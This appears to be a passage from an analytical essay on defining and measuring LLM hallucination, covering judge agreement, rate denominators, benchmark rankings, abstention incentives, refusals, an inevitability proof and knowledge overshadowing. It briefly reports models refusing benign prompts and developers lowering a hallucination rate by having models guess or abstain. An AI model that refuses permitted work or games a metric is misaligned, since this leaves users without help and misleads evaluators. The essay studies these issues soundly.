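| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

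GPT-5.4's labels changed the most between the two rules. Under the support rule, it marked 86% of the answers as hallucinations, while the human labeller marked 45%. Under the correctness rule, GPT-5.4 marked 48%. A paper using GPT-5.4 as the judge could therefore report either 86% or 48% as the "hallucination rate" of the same answers.

The new rule reduced false alarms but increased misses for every judge. This was a good trade-off for most of them, but Llama 3 8B became far too lenient. It missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, and its agreement with the human fell on the answers from two of the three models.

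The correctness prompt was longer than the support prompt and included a list of questions to work through, so the improvement might have come from the extra guidance. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by adding a long support prompt and a short correctness prompt. In this new run, kappa was 0.41 for the short support prompt and 0.31 for the long one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness prompts. The rule therefore mattered much more than the prompt's length. But both support prompts also told the judge not to use outside knowledge, so the difference could be due to the definition of hallucination or to whether the judge was allowed to check the facts.

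To test whether true additions were causing the false alarms, the researchers had a model delete everything except the direct answer from 140 answers that both people had labelled as free of hallucination. After excluding two bad deletions, they ran GPT-5-mini on both versions under the support rule. It wrongly marked 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones as hallucinated. Additions were therefore a major cause of the false alarms but not the only one.

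A "false alarm" here is an error only under the correctness rule. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the support prompt literally, so with that prompt it may have been the better judge of whether an answer goes beyond its reference. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed well with the human under both prompts, perhaps because it applied "not supported" loosely and did not flag harmless additions. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two judges differed. They also did not collect human labels under the support rule, which could have shown which judge applied it better.

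The correctness prompt also closely follows the human labellers' instructions, including how to treat vague answers. As in the test of the Constraint Score, the judge agreed better with people when it had the same rules as they did. The difference is that Valjakka and colleagues changed the rule and measured the effect, so readers can see how much of the agreement depends on it.

### Weaknesses that simple tests miss

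Before relying on the judges, Valjakka and colleagues tested each one on six simple cases, such as a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false detail. All seven judges got all six right, including Llama 3 8B, which later missed most of the real hallucinations. A judge can apparently apply a rule correctly in simple cases and still apply it badly to ordinary answers.

Length was one reason. The three best judges under the correctness rule disagreed with the human on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. A longer answer contains more claims, and one false claim is enough to change the label.

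A length limit cut off more than a quarter of the 900 answers mid-sentence. On these, kappa was 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.75 for the second human labeller. On complete answers, it was 0.81 and 0.83. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that automatic methods agree with a person substantially less well than another person does, which is true overall, though the best automatic judges came close on short and complete answers. Chat assistants often write much longer answers than any in this study, so the results for long answers are probably the better guide to everyday use.

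Older automatic methods did worse than the best judges. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, reached an average kappa of about 0.40 and mostly erred by missing hallucinations. At its standard cut-off, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another marked 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinations, and its kappa was at most 0.05. Several published tests of hallucination detectors have used labels from methods like these, so a detector that did well in one may have learned to predict short or conventionally worded answers instead of true ones.

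### Expert labellers

Anyone can look up the Yarra, but some claims need an expert to check them. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified.

Norman and colleagues developed 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. One asks whether someone with joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers has psoriatic arthritis. A short reference answer would not be enough to judge replies to this question. A good reply might say that the symptoms fit that condition but could have other causes, and a labeller needs medical training to judge whether a confident "yes" is a mistake. Norman and colleagues argue that experts have to be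 involved from the start, including when researchers write the questions, because people outside a field don't know which aspects of an answer matter.

Their definition would label some answers differently from both rules in the experiment on short questions. A statement counts as "unverified" if it has no source or if its source doesn't establish it. A correct account of who can vote in California would therefore be a hallucination if it cited nothing, even though it would pass the correctness rule.

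Defining hallucination by an expert's judgment also makes it harder to say the expert is wrong. Doctors disagree about diagnoses, and if one marks an answer as a hallucination and another does not, the definition gives no way to choose between them. An evaluator who uses this definition should have at least two experts label the same answers and report how often they agree, even though experts are expensive.

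### Which labels are easier to get right

None of these studies puts both kinds of label through the same test. Valjakka and colleagues compare two rules about claims, and neither concerns what the user intended. "I am not sure" passes the correctness rule although it leaves the question unanswered, and a true reply to a different question would also pass. The study therefore supports being explicit about what makes a claim false, but it does not support the narrow definition over the broad one. FAITHQA does concern what users ask for, but we have no figure for agreement between its annotators to compare with the kappa of 0.81.

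Whether a fault is an unmet request or a false claim is a poor guide to how hard it is to label. Some unmet requests are easier to detect than almost any false claim. Anyone can spot a reply in the wrong language, and a program can count the items in a list. Omissions like the mental-health chatbot's failure to mention a crisis line are much harder to detect, and most of GPT-5's warnings about them were false alarms.

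Judges also have to check facts to label many unmet requests. To decide whether a list of explorers meets the condition about Portugal, a judge has to know where Magellan was born. A judge who is wrong about his birthplace would mislabel both the request and the claim. Separate scores for false claims and unmet requests would then share some errors, and those errors could partly explain a correlation between the scores.

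A fair comparison would have two people label the same answers for unmet requests and false claims. For unmet requests, each person would need to extract the constraints from the original query independently, because a shared list removes the step where they are most likely to disagree. It would also help to ask the people who wrote the queries whether the answers gave them what they wanted. FAITHQA had no users to ask, because its queries came from GPT-4 and the researchers' own templates.

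## How the definition changes scores and rankings

Even if everyone agreed on how to label each answer, a hallucination rate would depend on which labels count as hallucinations and what total that count is divided by. Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests. Model A gives 70 good answers and 20 false ones, and says "I don't know" 10 times. Model B gives 60 good answers, 5 false ones and 10 that are true but incomplete, and says "I don't know" 25 times.

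| What counts as a hallucination | Divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | All 100 requests | 20% | 5% |
| False answers | Attempted answers (90 for A, 75 for B) | 22.2% | 6.7% |
| Every unmet request | All 100 requests | 30% | 40% |
| Every unmet request except abstentions | All 100 requests | 20% | 15% |

Model B looks better on every measure except the broad definition read literally, which reverses the ranking.

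A developer could improve most of these figures without helping users. A model that answers nothing scores 0% if we count false answers as a share of all requests. Dividing by attempts instead helps a little, but a model could still score 0% by answering one easy request correctly and declining the other 99. Counting every unmet request prevents both, but the resulting rate is 100% minus the share of good answers, so it adds nothing to an accuracy score. If we exempt abstentions from that count, Model B could cut its rate from 15% to 5% by replacing its ten incomplete answers with "I don't know", although most people would prefer an incomplete answer to none.

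Which model is better depends on how much worse a false answer is than any other failure. If a false answer costs w and every other unmet request costs 1, the totals are:

Model A: 20w + 10

Model B: 5w + 35

The totals are equal when w is 5/3, so Model B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a false answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an abstention or an incomplete answer. Scoring by the broad definition sets w to 1. Scoring by the narrow definition ignores the other failures, which is like making w unlimited. Most users would probably want a value in between.

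### Models that abstain often

Real models have produced the same reversal. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on the HalluLens set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia. They reported how often each model declined to answer for lack of knowledge, which they call a "false refusal", and how often its attempted answers were wrong. Here are the results for three of the models as shares of all questions, calculated from the published figures.

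| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 57% | 83% | 4% |
| False answers, as a share of attempts | 27% | 48% | 45% |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 12% | 8% | 43% |
| Every unmet request | 68% | 91% | 47% |

A different model ranks first on each measure. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's models in the test, had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B would have the lowest rate over all questions, although it answered only 9% of them correctly. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, so it would rank first if every unmet request counted as a hallucination.

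These models date from 2024, so the results are useful now only as an illustration. The name "false refusal" is a little unfair, because a model can train on a Wikipedia page without retaining every detail. Bang and colleagues assume that a model trained on Wikipedia should be able to answer a question taken from it, but Llama probably lacked the answers to some of the questions it declined.

Bang and colleagues scored longer answers on the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Because a model could do well on that measure by writing one safe sentence, they also measured how close each answer came to containing 32 supported claims. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on the first measure, 65% to 57%, but lower on the second, 59% to 65%. A combined score put them level at 58.5%. The target of 32 is arbitrary, and many good answers contain fewer claims, but without a target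 of this kind the test would have ignored omissions.

### Published hallucination rates

One of the most widely quoted hallucination rates today comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argued that a benchmark should test whether a model abstains when it lacks knowledge as well as whether its answers are correct. They wrote difficult questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the hallucination rate is:

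Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not all questions or all attempts. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. By this formula, Model A's rate is 67% and Model B's is 12.5%.

bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is a share of the 43% of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it hallucinated on 37% of all questions. Many people misread the rate, and the article rightly warned that it did not mean 86% of the model's answers were hallucinated.

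The blog Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gave about 1.5 confident false answers for every correct one. The true ratio was about 0.65. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. That description can't be right, because correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total.

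The formula can also give a model a higher hallucination rate after it improves. Suppose Model A learns the answers to the ten questions on which it used to abstain. It now gives 80 good answers and the same 20 false ones, but its hallucination rate rises from 67% to 100%, because every question it fails to answer correctly now gets a false answer. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how often a user will get a false answer.

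Artificial Analysis therefore publishes the rate alongside accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Abstentions do not affect the net score. When Cohere released Command A+ in May 2026, the model had the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). It avoided a false answer on 86% of the questions it did not get right, but it got only 9% of all questions right. It answered about 13% of all questions incorrectly, so its net score was −4.

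A different model led on each of the three measures in the version of the benchmark introduced in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54). Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 and Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so we can work out roughly how those two models' answers divided.

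| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | About 59% |
| False | About 22% | About 5% |
| Partial or not attempted | About 10% | About 37% |
| Every unmet request | 32% | About 41% |

These figures are almost the same as the invented ones for Model A and Model B. Carbon gives far fewer false answers, but Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

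Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, accuracy makes up 10% of the total and the share of failures that are not hallucinations makes up 5% (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Model A would earn 8.7 of those 15 points, and Model B, the more cautious model, would earn 10.4. Model B scores higher even though accuracy has twice the weight, because the two models differ much more in their hallucination rates than in their accuracy.

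Other published rates concern different tasks. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* has models summarise documents and uses an automatic checker to measure how often they introduce hallucinations. A model's rate there can therefore differ greatly from its rate on AA-Omniscience without either being wrong. The August 2025 edition also listed each model's answer rate, which helps readers spot a model that avoids errors by declining to summarise, but not one that avoids them by writing very short summaries.

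### A ranking that counts missed instructions

The rates from Artificial Analysis and Vectara count only false or unsupported content, but a ranking from the University of Hong Kong also counts failures to follow instructions. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, released in September 2025, scored 37 models on two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination conflicts with real-world information. A "faithful hallucination" contradicts the context or fails to follow the user's instructions. This second category includes omitted requirements, formatting errors and going beyond what the prompt asked for. Jiang, Lu and colleagues write in *Beware AI's Tall Tales* that they ran the tests in a Chinese-language context.

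Higher scores are better, and the final score is the plain average of the two, give or take rounding.

| Model | Factual | Faithful | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 (2nd) | 100 (joint 1st) | 86 (1st) |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 (1st) | 92 (6th) | 83 (3rd) |
| Grok 4 | 71 (3rd) | 80 (joint 13th) | 76 (5th) |
| o3 | 49 (joint 14th) | 100 (joint 1st) | 75 (6th) |
| o4-mini | 44 (joint 21st) | 96 (joint 4th) | 70 (10th) |
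| Yi-Lightning | 28 (36th) | 80 (joint 13th) | 54 (27th) |

Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) ranks first by one point if only factual errors count, but GPT-5 (Thinking) ranks first if missed instructions also count and the scores are weighted equally. Claude would then lead only if the factual score made up about 89% or more of the total.

The definition matters more further down the list. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 finished a point apart overall, but Grok 4 was 22 points better on facts and o3 was 20 points better on faithfulness to instructions and context. Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, got the same faithfulness score as Grok 4 but came second to last on facts.

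We should be careful with small differences in the faithfulness scores. All 37 scores are multiples of four, as they would be if the test had 25 items and each was either passed or failed. If so, o4-mini missed a perfect score by one item. The scores also don't show whether a model lost marks for contradicting a document or for bad formatting.

HKU Business School concludes that models tend to follow instructions strictly but make up facts, because most of them scored much higher on faithfulness than on factual accuracy. But the two scores come from different questions, and harder instructions with easier facts could have reversed the pattern. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for comparing the two kinds of failure. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is now mainly of interest for how it combines the scores.

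### How users rate abstentions

Whether an abstention should count against a model depends partly on how bad it is for the user. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions with prepared answers and rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four were abstentions, which the researchers call refusals. These read "I am unable to answer that question", sometimes with a reason.

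Participants liked correct answers best, false answers next and abstentions least. On average, they rated correct answers about 0.75 points above false ones, but answers of either kind about 1.9 points above abstentions. They did judge the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised participants' satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system abstained twice. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the accuracy of the system's answers about the same whether or not it sometimes abstained.

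These ratings are weak evidence that an abstention is at least as serious a failure as a false answer, though a supporter of the broad definition could cite them for that claim. Participants rated the answers without being told which were false, and those who believed a false answer suffered no harm. A person who had acted on false legal advice would probably rate it lower than "I am unable to answer".

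Half of the abstentions also replaced a correct answer, since people who saw no abstentions read nine correct and nine false answers, and those who saw two read eight of each. A model that abstained only when it would have been wrong might annoy people less, but the experiment doesn't test that. The ratings are better evidence of what people enjoy in the moment, which matters to companies that use such ratings to evaluate or train their models.

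### Rewards for guessing

Tests can give developers the same incentive as users' ratings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that most evaluations reward guessing because they mark answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right prizewinner, and a correct answer earns one mark while any other response, including "I don't know", earns none. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses will on average gain 30 marks and give 70 false answers.

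Taking marks off for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k marks and the chance of being right is p, the average value of a guess is:

p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses k marks and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one mark, as in the net score from Artificial Analysis, that threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% with a penalty of three marks and 90% with a penalty of nine.

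The same reasoning shows how a developer would improve each hallucination rate. The table shows when answering is better for the score, on average, than saying "I don't know".

| Score | When answering beats abstaining |
|---|---|
| False answers over all requests | Never |
| False answers over attempts | When the chance of a false answer is below the model's current rate |
| Every unmet request, with abstentions included | Whenever there is any chance of success |
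| Hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis | Never |
| Net score from Artificial Analysis | When the chance of being right is above 50% |

If abstentions count as unmet requests, the broad definition repeats the problem of rewarding guesses over abstentions. Suppose Model B guesses on the 25 requests where it used to abstain and gets five of them right. Its rate of unmet requests falls from 40% to 35%, so its developer can report a one-eighth drop in hallucinations even though the model's false answers have risen from 5 to 25.

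The narrow rates, by contrast, discourage answering. When the rate is calculated over all requests, even an answer with a 99% chance of being right adds to the expected number of false claims, so the safest policy is to say nothing. Neither definition gives a sensible incentive to a developer who optimises only one rate.

A supporter of the broad definition can reply that it only determines what counts as a failure, so an evaluator could still remove the incentive to guess by penalising false answers more heavily than abstentions. But the evaluator would then have to label false answers separately, which means giving up the single count.

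Another option is to accept "I don't know" as an answer, which the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* permits but does not require. A model that always says "I don't know" would then get a perfect score, unless the answer is accepted only when the model really doesn't know, which requires the evaluator to find out what the model knows. HalluLens approximates this by counting abstention as wrong on questions from Wikipedia and right on questions about things that do not exist. Kim and colleagues give expressed uncertainty its own category, which at least avoids having to call every abstention either a success or a hallucination.

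### Requests a model should not simply fulfil

Like abstentions, refusals can fail a request for a good reason. Suppose a test adds ten requests for help with making a nerve agent. Under the literal broad definition, a model that refuses all ten has hallucinated ten more times than one that supplies accurate instructions. Huang and colleagues avoid this by exempting malicious requests, but then the score depends on which requests the evaluator considers malicious.

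The exemption for refusals must not be too broad either. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one model fully refused 23.4% of benign prompts. If every refusal is exempt, those failures disappear from the score. If only justified refusals are exempt, someone has to judge each one. Two evaluators with different safety policies would then publish different hallucination rates for the same answers.

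When a user asks for confirmation of a false belief, fulfilling the request produces a falsehood. If a user writes, "Confirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia," the reply "Yes, Sydney is the capital" does what the user literally asked but is false. A literal reading of the broad definition would instead mark the correction, "No, the capital is Canberra," as the hallucination, because it doesn't confirm the user's claim.

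Few supporters would accept that result. They would probably say the user really wants to know the capital, so the correction meets the request and the confirmation does not. This is sensible, but it means judging requests by the user's interests instead of their wording. Scoring the Hong Kong ranking involves similar judgment on the factual side, where some questions contain a false fact or a contradictory premise that the model should identify.

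Users sometimes want a false statement. A teacher may ask for a paragraph arguing that Sydney is Australia's capital, so that pupils can find the mistake. A fact-checker that looked only at the output would mark the paragraph as hallucinated. It would give a better score to a model that inserted corrections, even though these would give away the mistake. Bang and colleagues exempt cases like these, noting that inventing facts can be good in fiction.

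A published hallucination rate partly reflects the mix of requests in the test. The more fiction, role-play and false premises the test includes, the more the rate depends on how the evaluator handles them.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The definition also affects claims about whether hallucination can be eliminated. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues argue mathematically that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out their definitions and theorems.

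The definition starts with a target function, f, that gives the one correct output, f(s), for every possible input s. The function has to be computable, meaning some program could work out f(s) for any s. A model trained on examples of f hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input for which its output differs from f(s).

The proof uses diagonalisation, a standard method in the theory of computation. Put every stage of every model in one long list, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and put every possible input in another list, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Then choose a target that disagrees with h₁ on s₁, with h₂ on s₂, with h₃ on s₃, and so on down the list. With only three models and yes-or-no answers, it might look like this:

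| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| h₂ | No | **No** | Yes |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Target, f | No | Yes | No |

The target's answers are the reverse of the bold ones on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one input wrong. The target is computable because a program can find f(s₃) by running h₃ on s₃ and returning a different answer.

A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. Let f(s₃) differ from the outputs of h₁, h₂ and h₃ on s₃, let f(s₄) differ from the outputs of the first four models on s₄, and so on. This needs more than two possible answers, but text allows many. Now h₃ is wrong on s₃ and every later input. The argument also applies to a single model, because one can list the stages of its training in the same way.

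The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate, but it proves less than the word "hallucination" suggests. The target is a function built to disagree with the models on the list, not a body of facts such as geography or medicine, and some model might get everything right for a different target. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about anything a user would ask.

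The proof also relies on counting every mismatch as a hallucination. If f(s) is "Canberra", then "Sydney", "It's Canberra" and "I don't know" all count because they are different strings, although the last two contain no false claim about the capital. Allowing a set of correct outputs, as Li and colleagues do, could fix the problem with paraphrases, but the treatment of abstention is more important.

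A program that replies "I don't know" to every input hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' definition whenever the target output is anything else, but it never hallucinates under the narrow definition. If "I don't know" can never count as a hallucination, the diagonal step in their proof no longer works, because no choice of target can make a model wrong on an input where it abstains.

A program could hold a checked list of capital cities, answer only questions that exactly match the list, and abstain on everything else. It would fail nearly all requests, so nearly all its outputs would be hallucinations under the broad definition, even though it would make no false claims as long as the list was right.

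Someone who believes hallucination is inevitable can answer that nobody wants such a program, and that any model useful enough to answer open-ended questions will sometimes be wrong. I think that is probably true of the models people want to use. But it is a claim about how well a useful model can recognise the limits of its knowledge, which the diagonal argument does not address. Published results are more informative. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gave false answers to about 4% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with roughly 70% for Claude Fable 5.1.

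Cossio concludes from the theorems that models cannot remove hallucination without outside help, such as knowledge bases, guardrails and human control. Those may be good precautions, but the proof is a poor reason for choosing a knowledge base in particular. A model with a finite database attached is still a program, so one can construct a target that the combined system gets wrong.

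## Do unmet requests and false claims have the same causes and remedies?

A database can supply a fact that a model never learned, but it cannot make the model list ten items, as the user asked, instead of nine. If every remedy worked on only one of these failures, calling both "hallucination" would hide a difference that developers need to know about. But if both failures had the same cause, a shared name would encourage researchers to try a fix for one on the other.

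### Four possible causes

A model may lack the knowledge it needs or misapply knowledge it has. Cossio traces the first problem to the network's earlier layers, which hold too little information about the subject, and the second to its later layers, which pick out the wrong detail. A model may also lose or misread a condition in the request, or its training may have rewarded it for answering when it should have stopped.

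Each of these could produce either failure, at least in principle.

| Possible cause | False claim | Unmet request | Remedy | Tests of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | An invented date of birth | Two explorers instead of three | Retrieval, meaning looking things up | On factual errors |
| Misapplied knowledge | A wrong answer that becomes right when the user rewords the question | A list entry that the model would reject if asked about it directly | Rephrasing | On factual errors |
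| Lost or misread constraint | A politician named as a singer | A proverb with its usual ending instead of the one requested | Constraint checking, or giving neglected words more weight | On both, mostly in separate studies |
| Training that rewards answering anyway | A confident guess | A summary of two articles when the user asked for three | Rewards for abstention, clarifying questions | Abstention on factual errors |

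The examples are only illustrations, because an output rarely shows what caused it. A list of two explorers could result from any of the four causes. Clarifying questions are the remedy with the least evidence. Hao and colleagues consider asking the user for a missing text an ideal response, but they did not test a way to make models ask.

### Errors that rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues' paraphrase test for classifying errors also helps distinguish missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions, each paraphrased in up to 30 ways, without letting the models look anything up. The paraphrases added no information, so a correct answer to any version showed that the model could recall the fact.

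This knowledge was often hard to reach. When at least one rewording corrected an error, the typical question still got a right answer on only 17% of paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama. An error that persists through 30 paraphrases might disappear on the thirty-first, so the test can overestimate how much knowledge is out of reach. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce nearly the same labels as the full set.

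Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on signs of the model's uncertainty. "Persistent" errors are those that no rewording corrected.

| | Errors that some rewording corrects | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by detectors | 36% | 34% |
| Missed by detectors, when the test also invited "I don't know" | 36% | 50% |
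| Corrected after detection | 30% | 4% |
| Corrected after detection, when the test also invited "I don't know" | 30% | 2% |

Inviting the model to admit ignorance moved most persistent errors into the separate category for expressed uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the remaining errors. The difference in correction is large, but the difference in detection is uncertain because individual detectors varied so much.

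Methods that Kim and colleagues classed as using external knowledge did better, correcting about 20% of persistent errors. This is weak evidence about ordinary retrieval, because the group contained only three methods. One transfers evidence from a larger model, and another edits a model's stored facts. The third, the Constraint Score, checks an answer against the request and supplies no facts. Kim and colleagues tested it on short factual questions, so their study doesn't show whether constraint checking helps with long requests.

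The correctable errors were also easier to fix from the start, because an error counts as correctable only if the model sometimes answers correctly. Almost any method that makes the model try again should therefore fix some of them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases and that the gap also appears for methods that don't involve rewording. This shows that the result isn't true by definition, but the persistent errors are still just as difficult.

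*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found a similar division in multiple-choice tests. One question was about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer, while the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. On the medical benchmark that included this question, changing the prompt's structure changed models' answers to more than half of the questions but barely affected their overall accuracy.

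Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mostly measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. Such a detector could catch the first model's error but would probably miss the second's. They also found that retrieval can reduce errors but introduce inconsistency, because a small change in the prompt can change which documents the system retrieves.

These studies divide factual errors into kinds, so they bear on unmet requests only by analogy. A similar test could ask for a poem with seven words in every line, worded ten different ways. If even one wording produced such a poem, the model evidently could meet the constraint. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separately measures whether small models can do a familiar task and whether they follow an instruction that conflicts with the task's usual aim. More facts are unlikely to help a model that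 can do the task but doesn't follow the instruction.

The rephrasing results suggest that different false claims need different fixes. This also weakens the argument that "hallucination" should exclude ignored instructions because they need different fixes from false claims. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not first checked whether rewording would help.

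### A cause that can produce both failures

The best candidate for a shared cause is "knowledge overshadowing", in which a familiar association makes a model neglect part of the prompt. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". The answer makes a false claim about Kim and fails one of the request's conditions.

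An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), gives a formal description. If a prompt contains conditions A and B, and y is the model's continuation, then A overshadows B when:

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

In other words, the model responds almost as if B were absent. This closely resembles Hao and colleagues' definition of intent hallucination, in which the answer depends on an altered set of constraints. Research on false claims and on unmet requests has therefore arrived at nearly the same formula.

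Overshadowing can also cause an unmet request without an obvious falsehood. In one task in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the model is told to give a proverb ending in "thoughts" and is given the opening "Action speaks louder than". A model that adds "words" completes a real proverb but doesn't follow the instruction.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in two groups that shared most of their wording but differed in one detail and in the correct ending. The researchers made one group between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They then measured how often a model gave the common ending when the prompt called for the rare one, relative to how often it recalled the common ending correctly. This rate, R, followed the rule:

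R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

P is how many times more common the first group was, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the rate. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing detail, and with model size.

Larger models usually retain more facts, so they might make fewer errors from missing knowledge, even if they make more from overshadowing. The largest model in these experiments had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so we can't assume that the rule holds for today's biggest systems.

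Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training. It hides parts of the prompt, compares the model's predictions with and without them, and gives more weight to the parts that had too little influence. They report gains of 27.9% on their own overshadowing test, 18.3% on NQ-Swap, and 13.1% on MemoTrap. NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned, and MemoTrap tests whether it can give familiar sayings unusual endings when instructed to. This is the clearest case of one remedy helping with both false answers and missed instructions, though MemoTrap covers only a narrow kind of instruction.

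Some of Hao and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. When asked for lists, models tended to name famous people or things that did not meet the conditions. The researchers suspect that models over-generalise from subjects common in their training data.

Overshadowing doesn't fully explain answers like the one about Magellan, in which the model mentioned the condition it was breaking. Hao and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the wrong answer was well known. They suggest that training models to explain their reasoning may lead them to mention the condition, but that would not explain why they still give the wrong answer.

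Training that rewards complete answers seems to explain invented articles more naturally than overshadowing does, particularly when the output describes the article as hypothetical. Hao and colleagues did not test either explanation by changing the training or the prompts, so their examples suggest causes without establishing them. The examples do suggest that "intent hallucination" covers several different faults.

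### One detector for eleven types of error

A shared name could still be useful if one tool can detect both unmet requests and false claims. *HAD* describes a single model trained to identify eleven types of hallucination, mark the faulty words and suggest a correction. Two of the types are failures to follow instructions, namely doing the wrong kind of task and missing a requirement such as format or length. Another type is omitting details from a supplied text when the task requires a complete account.

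The table gives F1 scores for eight of the types. The last column shows the effect of giving the detector relevant passages from Wikipedia, which the researchers tested only on factual errors.

| Type of error | F1 | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of task | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Missed requirement | 0.47 | Not tested |
| Omission from the supplied text | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Addition that the supplied text does not support | 0.85 | Not tested |
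| Wrong fact | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Facts wrongly connected or misinterpreted | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Invented person, thing or concept | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Invented claim about something real | 0.70 | 0.88 |

These scores don't clearly separate unmet requests from false claims. The detector was better at finding omissions than wrong facts, but better still at finding invented entities. Retrieval also affected the four factual types very differently. It nearly doubled the score for facts that the output had wrongly connected or misinterpreted, but barely helped with simple wrong facts. Some types had only 50 to 100 test examples, so small differences between scores mean little.

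A version of the detector that merged the types into one yes-or-no label was slightly less accurate than the version that separated them on the researchers' own test (87.8% against 89.1%), but it did better on several outside tests. A developer who only wants to flag bad answers could reasonably use either version.

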